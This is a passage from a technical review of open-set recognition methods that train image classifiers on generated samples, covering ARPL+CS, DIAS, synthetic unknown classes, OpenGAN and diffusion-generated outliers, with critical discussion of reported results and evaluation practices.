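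Lee and colleagues compared an extra class for outliers with uniform targets, using real house numbers as training outliers and CIFAR-10 as the known data. Both versions rejected house numbers almost perfectly. On photographs from TinyImageNet, AUROC was 0.052 with the extra class and 0.318 with uniform targets. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, since a network with an output for outliers can simply learn what house numbers look like. This explanation is plausible, but both versions did worse than guessing on the photographs, so the comparison gives little reason to use either.

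### Reciprocal points

Chen and colleagues combined a jointly trained generator with a new kind of classifier, ARPL (adversarial reciprocal point learning). Most classifiers learn what a cat looks like. ARPL learns a *reciprocal point* for each class, a vector that stands for everything outside it, and classifies an image as a cat if its features lie far from the reciprocal point of "cat". The distance from the reciprocal point $P^k$ serves as the logit for class k:

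$$d_k(x)=\frac1m\lVert f(x)-P^k\rVert^2-f(x)\cdot P^k$$

Here $f(x)$ is a vector of $m$ features. The first term grows as the features move away from the point, and the second increases the distance when the two vectors point in opposite directions.

For example, suppose the reciprocal point of "cat" is (−1, 0) and that of "dog" is (1, 0). An image with features (3, 0) has a distance of 11 from the cat point and −1 from the dog point, so the softmax gives "cat" a probability of almost 100%. An image with features (0, 0) has a distance of 0.5 from both points, so each class gets 50%.

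Distance alone would reward the network for pushing features outwards forever. ARPL therefore adds a penalty when the squared distance between an image and its own class's reciprocal point exceeds a learned margin R:

$$\mathcal L_o=\max\Big(\frac1m\lVert f(x)-P^y\rVert^2-R,\;0\Big)$$

The two losses should arrange the known classes around the edge of a bounded region and leave the middle for unknown inputs. Chen and colleagues expect unknown inputs to fall in the middle because networks tend to give unfamiliar images features of small magnitude. At test time, ARPL treats an input as unknown if its largest distance is small. Since the distances are the logits, this is the same as thresholding the maximum logit score.

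### Confusing samples

ARPL+CS adds "confusing samples" from a GAN. The generator maximises

$$\log D(G(z))+\beta H(z),\qquad H(z)=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}S_k\log S_k$$

where $S_k$ is the softmax of the squared distances between the generated image's features and the reciprocal points. The entropy H is largest when all these distances are equal. The classifier minimises its ordinary ARPL loss minus βH, so it too learns to make the distances equal on generated images. This has the same optimum as uniform-target training, with distances in place of ordinary logits.

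The entropy term favors equal distances to the reciprocal points, even if those distances are large, although Chen and colleagues describe it as drawing samples close to all the points. In the example above, features of (0, 5) lie at a distance of 13 from both points, which maximizes the entropy. The image still scores as more "known" than the cat, whose largest distance is 11. The margin does not prevent this, because it applies only to known images. The method therefore still relies on unfamiliar images tending to have small features.

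Taken literally, the formula also gives the classifier little influence over the generator. With six known classes, H cannot exceed 0.30, so with β at 0.1 the term adds at most 0.03 to the generator's objective. Raising the discriminator's output from 0.50 to 0.515 adds the same amount.

Chen and colleagues needed two safeguards to make the samples useful. First, ARPL+CS applies batch normalisation separately to real and generated images because their statistics differ. Batch normalisation rescales features by their mean and spread within a training batch. Second, ARPL+CS follows each update that includes generated images with an extra update on known images alone.

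The next table gives the AUROC with each safeguard removed, for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Unknown: CIFAR-100 | Unknown: house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ARPL, no generated samples | .897 | .932 |
| ARPL+CS without separate normalisation | .888 | .909 |
| ARPL+CS without the extra update | .897 | .956 |
| ARPL+CS | .903 | .966 |

Without separate normalisation, the generated samples did more harm than good. The samples helped far more with house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10, than with the similar photographs of CIFAR-100. A drawback of separate normalisation is that the network normalises every test image with the statistics for known images, which it never applied to generated samples in training. What it learned from those samples can therefore affect its test predictions only through the weights it uses for both known and generated images.

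### What the confusing samples add

On the standard tests, Chen and colleagues report AUROC and the open-set classification rate (OSCR). Like AUROC, OSCR averages over all thresholds, but it counts a known image only if the classifier accepts it and labels it correctly.

| Test | AUROC, ARPL | AUROC, ARPL+CS | OSCR, softmax | OSCR, ARPL | OSCR, ARPL+CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | .996 | .997 | .992 | .994 | .995 |
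| SVHN | .963 | .967 | .928 | .940 | .943 |
| CIFAR-10 | .901 | .910 | .838 | .866 | .879 |
| CIFAR+10 | .965 | .971 | .909 | .935 | .947 |
| CIFAR+50 | .943 | .951 | .885 | .916 | .929 |
| TinyImageNet | .762 | .782 | .608 | .623 | .659 |

The generated samples raise both scores slightly on all six tests. On CIFAR-10 they add 0.009 to the AUROC, with a standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.007 between splits, and on TinyImageNet they add 0.020. Most of ARPL+CS's high score on CIFAR-10 comes from the classifier, which reaches 0.901 without a generator.

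Chen and colleagues' AUROC table also lists 0.677 for a softmax threshold on CIFAR-10, a figure copied from Neal and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues' own softmax classifier must have done much better, because its OSCR was 0.838. OSCR counts only correctly labelled images, so it cannot exceed AUROC for the same score and splits. The classifier's AUROC was therefore at least 0.838, and ARPL's advantage is at most 0.063 instead of 0.224.

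Chen and colleagues report results on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet for ARPL but not for ARPL+CS. Their largest test of the generator used photographs from 173 classes, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. With photographs from other classes as the unknown data, AUROC was 0.723 for softmax, 0.742 for ARPL and 0.752 for ARPL+CS.

### When the generator is too good, or not good enough

With a perfect generator, the classifier would learn to be less certain about known images. By the formula for $p_{\text{cat}}$, with six classes and a weight of 0.1 on the generated samples, its optimal confidence in the correct class would be 92% for every known image. This would only be label smoothing, a common technique that trains a classifier on slightly softened labels. The classifier would learn nothing about the space outside the known classes, because no generated samples would fall there.

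A poor generator has the opposite problem, because the classifier can recognise blurs or noise by some crude property and learn to be unsure about them without tightening the boundary around the known classes. Lee and colleagues saw this with ready-made outliers, where real photographs improved detection more than random noise did.

The KL or entropy term is supposed to keep the generator between these extremes, but its effect weakens during training. Once the classifier is undecided everywhere outside the known data, all images there satisfy the term equally well. Only the discriminator still pushes the generator in a particular direction, toward images that look like known ones. The weight β then determines where the generator stops, and the known data provide no way to choose the right value.

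Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, proved that a version of the perfect-generator problem arises in semi-supervised learning, where a classifier trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. In their setting, a single network acts as both discriminator and K+1 classifier, with generated images as the extra class. They first show that a perfect generator does not help. With such a generator, for any classifier that fits the labelled images, however badly it generalises, some solution of the K+1 objective makes the same predictions among the known classes. The objective therefore gives no reason to prefer a classifier that generalises better.

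Their second result describes a generator that does help, one whose samples fill the gaps between the classes in feature space. They call it a *complement generator*. The proof fixes the logit of class K+1 at 0, as OSRCI does, and uses the fact that the other logits are linear functions of the features:

1. Suppose the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog and gives it a "dog" logit of 2.
2. A labelled dog has a "dog" logit of, say, 3.
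3. On the straight line between their features, the "dog" logit must stay between 2 and 3.
4. The line crosses the gap between cats and dogs, where training on generated samples has pushed every known logit to 0 or below.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so a classifier that has learned the generated samples cannot make the mistake. The proof assumes that the samples cover the gaps densely and that every real image has at least one positive logit. *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) argues that full coverage is too strong a requirement, and that an imperfect generator is enough if some of its samples have features on the lines between the features of real images. PROSER builds its mixtures in much the same way.

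The theorem is about telling known classes apart, such as cats and dogs, and it applies only partly to open-set recognition. Low logits in the gaps between classes also make the classifier reject unknown inputs that land there, but they don't help it reject a truck whose features coincide with those of a cat.

### The link to semi-supervised learning

Engelbrecht and du Preez (2023), in *On the Link Between Generative Semi-Supervised Learning and Generative Open-Set Recognition*, argue that researchers in the two fields discovered the same method. Both versions require a generator that produces unrealistic images, and both use these images to lower the classifier's confidence between and around the known classes. If they are right, a GAN designed for one task should also work for the other.

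Engelbrecht and du Preez tested this with ARPL+CS and a feature-matching GAN, an older semi-supervised method. The GAN's generator is trained only to match the average features of real images, rather than to fool a discriminator. This goal is loose enough that many of its samples fall outside the real data. They added the GAN to the ARPL+CS code so that both methods used the same training settings. Each entry in the table gives accuracy on the known classes, followed by AUROC. The softmax and ARPL classifiers were trained only on the labelled images.

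| Known data | Labels per class | Softmax | ARPL | Feature matching | ARPL+CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 100 | 13.8%, .412 | 10.3%, .537 | 83.4%, .880 | 81.5%, .902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 62.7%, .670 | 61.5%, .695 | 78.7%, .752 | 77.6%, .770 |
| CIFAR-10 | all | 90.2%, .838 | 89.2%, .845 | 92.2%, .859 | 90.1%, .871 |
| CIFAR-10, six classes | all | 93.4%, .853 | 93.9%, .901 | 95.6%, .878 | 94.5%, .910 |

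The unknown images came from CIFAR-10 in the first row, from CIFAR-100 in the next two, and from the four remaining classes in the last row. Engelbrecht and du Preez call the two GANs' results near-identical and conclude that they have proved the link.

That conclusion goes too far, because two methods can score similarly for different reasons. The scores also differ in the same way in all four rows, with feature matching higher on accuracy and ARPL+CS higher on AUROC. In the last row, the standard open-set test, ARPL without generated samples beats feature matching by 0.023, so the kind of classifier mattered more there than the generator.

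Their second experiment is even harder to reconcile with the theory. It includes Dai and colleagues' GAN, whose design follows most directly from the idea of filling the gaps. With 100 labels per class on SVHN, this GAN classified 92.3% of known images correctly but had an AUROC of only 0.630. Triple-GAN, another semi-supervised method, scored 94.9% and 0.982. Engelbrecht and du Preez offer the smaller network and simpler training of Dai and colleagues' GAN as a possible explanation. Even so, a method can evidently get the boundaries between known classes nearly right and still be poor at rejecting unknown classes.

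The experiments support the more modest claim that generated samples can help with both tasks at once, and that some semi-supervised GANs reject unknown inputs well without any changes.

### How hard are GAN samples?

In *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition*, Moon, Park and colleagues (2022) asked how much GAN samples challenge a classifier. They trained a classifier only on known classes from CIFAR-10 and tested it on GAN-generated images. They measured how well its scores separated these images from known ones, and how far apart the two groups lay. The GAN images usually landed near the class boundaries and only sometimes inside them. They conclude that such images are moderately difficult and cannot prepare a classifier for unknown objects that share the distinguishing features of a known class.

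They attribute this to training the generator against a discriminator. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator scores as realistic, but a sample's difficulty depends on the classifier, which may rely on quite different features from the discriminator. The KL term does not help, since it steers the generator away from images that the classifier is confident about.

Their method, DIAS, therefore trains on samples at three difficulty levels. A GAN with essentially the same objective as Lee and colleagues' generates the moderate samples, and a second network, the Copycat, generates the easy and hard ones.

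The Copycat has the same architecture as the classifier, nine convolutional layers in three groups, and receives the same real images. Its earlier groups learn to reproduce the classifier's features at the same depth, by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{imi}}=\sum_{j\in\text{hard}}\big\lVert F^{\,j}_{\text{copy}}-F^{\,j}_{\text{cls}}\big\rVert_1$$

The Copycat also learns to classify the images, which keeps it from becoming an exact duplicate. DIAS takes features from the middle of the Copycat and feeds them into the remaining layers of the classifier. If the classifier's features for a cat image are (4, 0, 2), the Copycat's might be (3.6, 0.3, 2.2). The Copycat's features are slightly wrong but close enough for the later layers to classify as a cat, so they make a hard sample. The Copycat's last part has no imitation loss, so its features have little in common with the classifier's and make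 easy samples.

Labelling a hard sample "unknown" outright would be risky, because it is almost a known image. DIAS instead mixes the original label $y$ with a uniform one:

$$\tilde y=(1-\alpha)\,y+\frac{\alpha}{K}\,(1,\dots,1)$$

Easy and moderate samples have α = 1, which is plain uniform-target training. Hard samples have α = 0.5, so with six known classes, the target for a hard cat sample is 58% "cat" and 8% for each other class. For hard samples, setting α = 1 sharply reduced performance, and setting α = 0 taught the classifier nothing about unfamiliarity.

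The soft label also determines the rejection threshold. The classifier learns to give hard samples 58% confidence, and Moon and colleagues subtract 5 percentage points on every dataset, so DIAS rejects anything below 53% here. With this threshold, macro-F1 was within 0.004 of the score at the best possible threshold on four tests, and 0.017 below it on MNIST. This is a practical advantage, since most other methods leave the user to find a threshold.

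### What the hard samples contribute

Moon and colleagues retrained PROSER and ARPL+CS on common splits, with the same network for all methods. The table gives the AUROC.

| Test | PROSER | ARPL+CS | DIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | .964 | .991 | .992 |
| SVHN | .930 | .946 | .943 |
| CIFAR-10 | .801 | .819 | .850 |
| CIFAR+10 | .898 | .904 | .920 |
| CIFAR+50 | .881 | .901 | .916 |
| TinyImageNet | .684 | .710 | .731 |

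DIAS leads on every test except SVHN, but two of its rivals scored well below their published results. On CIFAR-10, ARPL+CS scored 0.819, down from the published 0.910, and PROSER scored 0.801, down from 0.891. Both drops are about three times DIAS's lead over ARPL+CS. On TinyImageNet, smaller images may explain part of the drop, since Chen and colleagues used 64 by 64 pixels and Moon and colleagues used 32 by 32.

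The ablation shows which samples matter. It uses classes from CIFAR-100 and reports AUROC at four levels of openness.

| Generated samples | 22.5% | 29.3% | 55.3% | 68.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .723 | .717 | .789 | .773 |
| Easy | .725 | .725 | .787 | .784 |
| Moderate (GAN) | .737 | .725 | .792 | .811 |
| Hard | .766 | .748 | .811 | .809 |
| All three | .769 | .756 | .816 | .840 |

Hard samples alone give most of the benefit at the three lower levels. At the highest level, the GAN's samples are just as useful, and combining the two works clearly better than using either alone. Easy samples add almost nothing by themselves, which is consistent with the problem of the poor generator.

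The effects appear much larger in a second ablation, measured in macro-F1, where the score on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.704 to 0.777 with GAN samples. Some of that gain may come from better training, because the 0.704 is the softmax result from Yue and colleagues' paper.

Hard samples may not work by imitating unknown classes. They are distorted features of known images with softened labels, and softened labels alone can change a classifier's confidence. DIAS also raised accuracy on the known classes of TinyImageNet from 65.3% to 70.0%, which suggests that the samples improve the classifier in general. Moon and colleagues do not report a control that softens the labels of undistorted images, so it is unclear how much of the effect is due to the Copycat's distortions.

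### Ten kinds of unknown

To make their samples more varied, Lee and colleagues tried an extra term that penalises similarity between generated images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the term raised AUROC on photographs of scenes from 0.751 to 0.807 but lowered accuracy on the known classes from 81.4% to 80.6%. They made it optional because the gains were uneven and it complicated training.

Jang (2021), in *Synthetic Unknown Class Learning for Learning Unknowns*, uses class labels to encourage variety in the generated images. Unlike in ARPL+CS and DIAS, the classifier has ten extra outputs, one for each synthetic unknown class. The generator receives the number of one of these classes and must produce an image that fools the discriminator and that the classifier assigns to that class. If it produced the same image for all ten numbers, the classifier could not assign each image to its intended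 class. The generator can still produce the same image repeatedly within a class.

A second classifier, the teacher, is trained in advance on known classes only and filters out generated images that are too realistic. The main classifier skips any generated image on which the teacher is more confident than it is on the least certain 1% of training images. At test time, the "unknown" score is the product of one minus the teacher's highest probability and the main classifier's total probability for the ten extra classes. If the teacher's highest probability is 60% and the extra classes total 70%, the score is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

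With the digits 0 to 5 as known classes, some generated images looked like a 6, 7, 8 or 9. The method's AUROC was 0.791 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.807 for GFROSR, and 0.674 on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.608. In an ablation with digits as known classes and letters as unknown classes, the generated samples made no significant difference when the test included only a few letters, but clearly helped when it included many, which is where variety should matter most.

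## OpenGAN: generating features and keeping the discriminator

*OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) uses a GAN's discriminator to separate known inputs from unknown ones. In ARPL+CS and DIAS, the discriminator only helps to train the generator, and the classifier has to recognise unknown inputs by itself. OpenGAN trains its GAN to imitate the features of an already trained K-class network. The full method also trains on real outliers, which most of the earlier methods do not use.

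### A detector on top of a finished classifier

OpenGAN first takes an image's feature vector from the layer of the K-class network just before the logits. The discriminator D then estimates the probability that this vector comes from a known class. If the estimate is below a threshold, OpenGAN labels the image "unknown". Otherwise, it keeps the K-class network's prediction. For example, a truck might get a probability of 84% for "cat" from the K-class network but only 10% for "known" from D, so OpenGAN would label it "unknown".

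As Salehi and colleagues note, the K-class network stays frozen while the GAN trains, so its closed-set accuracy cannot change. PROSER and ARPL+CS change the classifier itself, which may reduce its accuracy. The drawback of freezing is that the discriminator can use only the information in the existing features. Like AOSR, it cannot separate a truck from a cat if the network gives both the same features.

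For image classification, Kong and Ramanan use an 18-layer network that produces feature vectors of 512 numbers. The generator turns 64 random numbers into an artificial feature vector of the same length. This is much easier than producing a realistic image, which they consider unnecessary for open-set recognition. For comparison, they also built a version whose generator and discriminator work with pixels instead of features.

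The choice of layer seems to matter. In plots of the outputs of a network trained on TinyImageNet, the logits of known and unknown images overlapped. The features one layer earlier separated them better, and scaling every feature vector to the same length improved the separation further. OpenGAN attributes this to logits being too invariant, meaning that the last layer has already dropped much of the information that could reveal an unfamiliar object.

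### Known data, real outliers and generated data

The discriminator learns from three sources at once. Kong and Ramanan write the objective as

$$\max_D\min_G\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{known}}[\log D(x)]+\lambda_o\,\mathbb E_{\bar x\sim\text{outliers}}[\log(1-D(\bar x))]+\lambda_G\,\mathbb E_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term rewards D for high scores on features of known images. The second rewards low scores on features of real outliers, and the third does the same for generated features. The generator G affects only the third term, which it lowers by producing features that D scores highly. The weights $\lambda_o$ and $\lambda_G$ set the influence of the outliers and the generated features, respectively.

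Setting either weight to zero gives a simpler method. With $\lambda_G=0$, D is a binary classifier that learns to separate known data from real outliers. It works well if those outliers resemble the unknown test inputs, but it can overfit to the training outliers. With $\lambda_o=0$, the objective is that of an ordinary GAN, and Kong and Ramanan call this variant OpenGAN-0. It trains without real outliers but still needs some to choose among saved discriminators.

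A K+1 classifier trained on real outliers is another natural rival, with the probability of class K+1 as its "unknown" score.

### Why the last checkpoint fails

Earlier researchers had tried a GAN's discriminator as a detector and found that it worked badly. The best possible discriminator for a fixed generator shows why. If $p_K$, $p_O$ and $p_G$ are the densities of known, outlier and generated features at a point x, the objective is largest when

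$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_K(x)}{p_K(x)+\lambda_o\,p_O(x)+\lambda_G\,p_G(x)}$$

The perfect-generator problem also affects the discriminator in OpenGAN-0, where the denominator has no middle term. If the generator becomes perfect, $p_G$ equals $p_K$, and with $\lambda_G=1$ the discriminator gives every known feature a score of 0.5. The training data include no other features, so a truck could receive any score.

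GANs rarely reach that point in practice, but longer training still doesn't reliably help. Kong and Ramanan saved the discriminator throughout 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and measured how well each saved version separated known from unknown images. The best versions came from the middle of training.

Kong and Ramanan pick the discriminator checkpoint that scores best on a validation set of known images and real outliers, because good checkpoints are difficult to find without real outliers. Picking the checkpoint that best separates known features from generated ones would need no extra data, but this ability had no correlation with the ability to separate known from unknown images. Telling known from generated features was also much easier, so a discriminator could do it very well and still be poor at separating known from unknown images.

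Training on real outliers should make the choice of checkpoint less critical. If the generator is perfect and $\lambda_G$ is 0.2, then by the formula D gives known features a score of 0.83 and features that occur only among outliers a score of 0, so it remains useful at least near the outliers. In their test across datasets, Kong and Ramanan use the last checkpoint for the full OpenGAN and select one only for OpenGAN-0.

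### Results on single-dataset splits

The first experiment uses four of the standard tests. OpenGAN-0 is the only OpenGAN version included, because the setting allows no training on outliers. The table gives the AUROC that Kong and Ramanan report. The nearest-neighbour method scores an image by its distance to the closest training image.

| Test | Softmax threshold | Nearest neighbour, pixels | Nearest neighbour, features | OpenGAN-0, pixels | OpenGAN-0, features |
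|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | .977 | .931 | .981 | .987 | .999 |
| SVHN | .886 | .534 | .888 | .881 | .988 |
| CIFAR-10 | .757 | .544 | .801 | .971 | .973 |
| TinyImageNet | .577 | .528 | .692 | .795 | .907 |

OpenGAN-0 on features also beats the best results Kong and Ramanan list for other methods, 0.950 on CIFAR-10 and 0.809 on TinyImageNet. However, the softmax baseline is weaker than it should be. Its scores on SVHN and TinyImageNet are identical to those from Neal and colleagues' 2018 experiments with a small network, and a calibrated softmax score reaches 0.713 on TinyImageNet.

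The nearest-neighbour method performs clearly better on features than on pixels, where it is close to chance for every dataset except MNIST. This fits Bendale and Boult's argument against measuring distance in pixels. OpenGAN-0 also performs better on features for SVHN and TinyImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, however, OpenGAN-0 does almost as well on pixels, at 0.971. The pixel discriminator is trained without class labels or unknown images, only to tell photographs of six classes from a generator's imitations of them. It is unclear why this training would make it reject the other four classes almost perfectly. Part of the score may come from using real unknown images to choose the checkpoint.

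### Choosing and testing on the same classes

Vaze and colleagues' controlled setting forbids using extra data to train or choose a model. OpenGAN-0 breaks this rule by using real unknown images to choose a checkpoint, which most of the methods it competes with in the table don't do. Its score is therefore not comparable with those of methods that choose a checkpoint without such images.

The objection is more serious if the images used to choose the checkpoint come from the same unknown classes as the test images, as they do in the single-dataset experiment. In their slides, Kong and Ramanan describe training on known classes and validating on known and unknown ones, with no separate test set. In the paper, they likewise describe using the same validation set to choose the checkpoint and to compute the AUROC they report.

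A made-up example shows how this can inflate a score. Suppose one checkpoint has an AUROC of 0.90 on trucks and 0.60 on frogs, while another has 0.65 on trucks and 0.85 on frogs. If trucks are the unknown class for both selection and testing, the first checkpoint is chosen and the reported score is 0.90. If frogs were used for selection instead, the second would be chosen, and its score on trucks would be 0.65. Adding more truck images wouldn't remove the bias, because it comes from knowing the unknown test class during selection.

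*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, names *OpenGAN* among the works that tune on test outliers and warns that this leads to overoptimistic results. Kong and Ramanan themselves criticise an earlier method, in their supplement, for choosing its model on the test set. They evidently considered their validation set legitimate, but in this experiment it was in effect a test set.

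The figures of 0.973 and 0.907 are therefore best read as what OpenGAN-0 can reach when someone already has examples of the unknown classes. A stricter version of the CIFAR-10 test would use two of the four unknown classes to choose the checkpoint and report the score on the other two.

### Outliers from a different dataset

Kong and Ramanan reply that the outliers used to choose a checkpoint need not resemble those in the test. Their second experiment supports this. They treat all 200 classes of TinyImageNet as known and take outliers from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR or Cityscapes. They use one of these datasets for training or for choosing a checkpoint, then test whether the detector rejects images from the others. For instance, if the house numbers in SVHN are used first, the test outliers are the handwritten digits in MNIST, the small photographs in CIFAR and the street scenes in Cityscapes.

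This comparison is also fairer because the competing methods are trained on the same outliers. Kong and Ramanan report a mean AUROC of 0.984 for OpenGAN, 0.936 for the K+1 classifier and 0.918 for the binary classifier.

These means include cases in which the same dataset supplied both the outliers and the test images, which are easy for any method that trains on outliers. Without these cases, OpenGAN's mean falls only to 0.980, while the binary classifier's falls to 0.893, so OpenGAN ranks about 2% of pairs wrongly and the binary classifier about 11%. Both train on the same real outliers and use their last checkpoint, so they differ mainly in OpenGAN's use of generated features. This gap is the best evidence in the paper that generated samples help.

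OpenGAN-0 also scores 0.980 without the matching cases. So training on real outliers brought no further gain once they had been used to select the checkpoint. This partly answers the objection, because these outliers came from a different dataset than the test images.

This test doesn't show whether OpenGAN-0 can reject new classes of the same kind as the known ones. Digits and street scenes look very different from TinyImageNet's photographs, so a detector can reject them without recognizing what they show. Even the CIFAR images may not be a good test. When Zhang and colleagues later combined the two collections, they removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images because their content overlapped with CIFAR's. Unless Kong and Ramanan also removed overlapping images, some of their "unknown" images showed known classes, and a detector with a near-perfect score must have separated them by something other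 than class, such as image quality.

### Ignored pixels in street scenes

The third experiment applies OpenGAN to individual pixels. Cityscapes consists of street photographs in which people have labelled every pixel, and its benchmark scores 19 classes, such as road, car and person. The benchmark excludes the remaining pixels, which belong to things like bridges, caravans and guard rails, so most networks never train on them. In Kong and Ramanan's example, a leading network labels a child's stroller as a motorcycle. This mistake could matter for a self-driving car, which needs to manoeuvre differently around each.

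Kong and Ramanan treat the ignored pixels as the unknown class. They use 2,965 images for training, 10 for choosing the model and 500 for testing. HRNet, the frozen network in this experiment, computes 720 features for each pixel. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | Real outliers in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN-0, pixels | No | .549 |
| OpenGAN-0, features | No | .709 |
| K+1 network | Yes | .755 |
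| Binary classifier, features | Yes | .861 |
| OpenGAN, features | Yes | .885 |

Real outliers make a much larger difference here than generated features. Adding them to OpenGAN-0 raises the AUROC by 0.176, while adding generated features to the binary classifier raises it by 0.024. In the test across datasets, by contrast, OpenGAN-0 did far better than the binary classifier. Real outliers probably help more here because most unknown pixels in the Cityscapes test belong to the same ignored categories as the training outliers. A detector trained on many guard rails labelled "unknown" benefits less from artificial examples.

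This also makes the test less open than it seems. Zhang and colleagues require the outliers used for training and testing to come from different classes, because otherwise the task becomes ordinary supervised classification. Kong and Ramanan do show one object that seems truly new, a large street stall selling clothes. They searched the training images by hand and found no stall that sold clothes.

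Another experiment varied the number of training images that supplied outliers. The next table gives OpenGAN's AUROC for some of these numbers.

| Images with outliers | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | .761 | .849 | .891 | .873 | .891 | .885 |
| Pixels | .607 | .643 | .672 | .711 | .748 | .746 |

The version trained on features performed better with outliers from ten images than the version trained on pixels did with outliers from 2,900. The pixel version's generator produced patches with realistic colours, so the look of its samples does not explain its worse performance. To see what the feature version's generator had produced, Kong and Ramanan looked up the real training patch whose features were closest to each generated vector. Many of these patches showed ignored objects, which suggests that the generated features are close to those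 of real unknown objects.

The feature version stopped improving after about 200 images, and its score then varied by up to 0.018. Kong and Ramanan suspect that the random starting weights considerably affect GAN training. OpenGAN's lead of 0.024 over the binary classifier is not much larger than this variation, so it is weak evidence for generated features. The generated features also had little influence in the final model. Each training batch contained 5,000 known pixels, 2,500 outlier pixels and 2,500 generated ones, but the best $\lambda_G$ for 2,900 images was 0.05, which gave the generated features a twentieth of the weight of the real outliers.

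The K+1 network may score low mainly because its training data is imbalanced, rather than because it has an extra class. Only about 12% of the training pixels are outliers, and Kong and Ramanan think OpenGAN does better because it samples known and unknown pixels more evenly. The binary classifier also beats the K+1 network by 0.106 without any generated features, which supports this explanation.

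### A replication with separate validation classes

Zhang and colleagues retested OpenGAN under stricter rules, on a benchmark where the outliers used to choose a model share no classes with those in the test. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the known data, for example, the validation outliers are 1,000 images from 20 TinyImageNet classes that the test leaves out. OpenGAN could therefore still use real outliers to choose its checkpoint. They list it among the methods that don't train on outliers, so their version corresponds to OpenGAN-0.

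The unknown datasets fall into a "near" group, which resembles the known data, and a "far" group. For CIFAR-10, the near group consists of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far group includes digits, textures and scenes. The table gives the average AUROC over three training runs. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Known data | OpenGAN, near | OpenGAN, far | Maximum softmax score, near | Maximum softmax score, far |
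|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | .537 | .546 | .880 | .907 |
| CIFAR-100 | .660 | .679 | .803 | .778 |
| ImageNet-200 | .598 | .732 | .833 | .901 |

OpenGAN did worse than the maximum softmax score in every comparison, and on CIFAR-10 it was barely better than guessing. Both methods used the same kind of 18-layer network, which was 95.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, so a poor classifier cannot explain OpenGAN's results.

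Selection on the test classes probably inflated Kong and Ramanan's single-dataset scores, but it cannot explain the whole gap. In their cross-dataset test, OpenGAN-0 reached 0.980 even when the outliers for selection and testing came from different collections. The unknown images in that test included digits and house numbers, as Zhang and colleagues' far group does. The two studies also used different known data and training settings, and the new code may not reproduce every detail the method depends on.

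Unstable training is another possible cause. On the far group for CIFAR-10, OpenGAN's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.155 over the three runs, compared with 0.004 for the maximum softmax score. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran each method only once, and a single run is weak evidence about a method that varies this much. Zhang and colleagues left OpenGAN out of their tests on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet because it would have needed substantial changes to work there.

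## Diffusion models and physics-conditioned GANs as sources of unknown samples

Most of the GANs described so far learned only from the known classes and often produced poor photographic images. Many newer methods instead use a diffusion model pretrained on billions of images.

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, it receives an image $x_0$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$,

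$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

and learns to predict the noise. The value of $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises, so the last steps contain practically no image. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A text-to-image model also receives an encoded description, such as "a photo of a truck", which steers the result.

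Most of the methods below use Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that was trained on 5 billion image-caption pairs from the web, according to *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023). Those images show far more than any set of known classes, so a method can generate convincing images that fall outside the known classes.

### Has the generator already seen the unknown classes?

Stable Diffusion's training data almost certainly include trucks, so if trucks are the unknown class in a test, they are unknown to the classifier but not to the generator. This helps someone who just wants a better classifier, but it is a problem for a test of open-set recognition because the generated samples can pass on information about the unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues' controlled setting would rule out a pretrained generator. A good score on trucks is also weak evidence of how well the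 classifier would handle objects missing from the generator's training data, such as a product that doesn't exist yet.

The usual safeguards do not address the possibility that the diffusion model may have seen the test classes during training. Du and colleagues chose test categories that do not overlap with ImageNet, which keeps them separate from the known classes. But their unknown images show plants, scenes and textures, which are common on the web. A proper control would train one diffusion model without the test classes and another with them, then compare the resulting detectors. None of the studies discussed here includes this control.

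One of their experiments suggests that access to other concepts isn't enough by itself. With 100 ImageNet classes as the known data, they prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of the other 900 and trained a detector on the generated images. Its AUROC was 0.878, lower than the 0.900 of a plain softmax threshold.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, came closer to a control. They worked with object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and label it. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got 90 categories. They then used Stable Diffusion to paint these objects onto the road or over known objects, and trained the detector to label them as an additional class, which makes it a full K+1 output. Without generated objects, the detector had an average precision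 of 5.2 out of 100 on LostAndFound, a dataset of real road obstacles. With 15,604 generated objects, it reached about 32, while its score on known objects fell from 40.4 to 38.7.

Twenty of the 90 categories also appear in the test sets. Ilyas and colleagues removed these 20 and retrained, then did the same with 20 categories that are not in the test sets. The table gives average precision on LostAndFound for two detectors. Grounding DINO also takes text as input.

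| Generated categories | DINO-DETR | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 32.0 | 29.2 |
| Without 20 that appear in the tests | 30.5 | 25.6 |
| Without 20 that do not | 31.5 | 25.1 |

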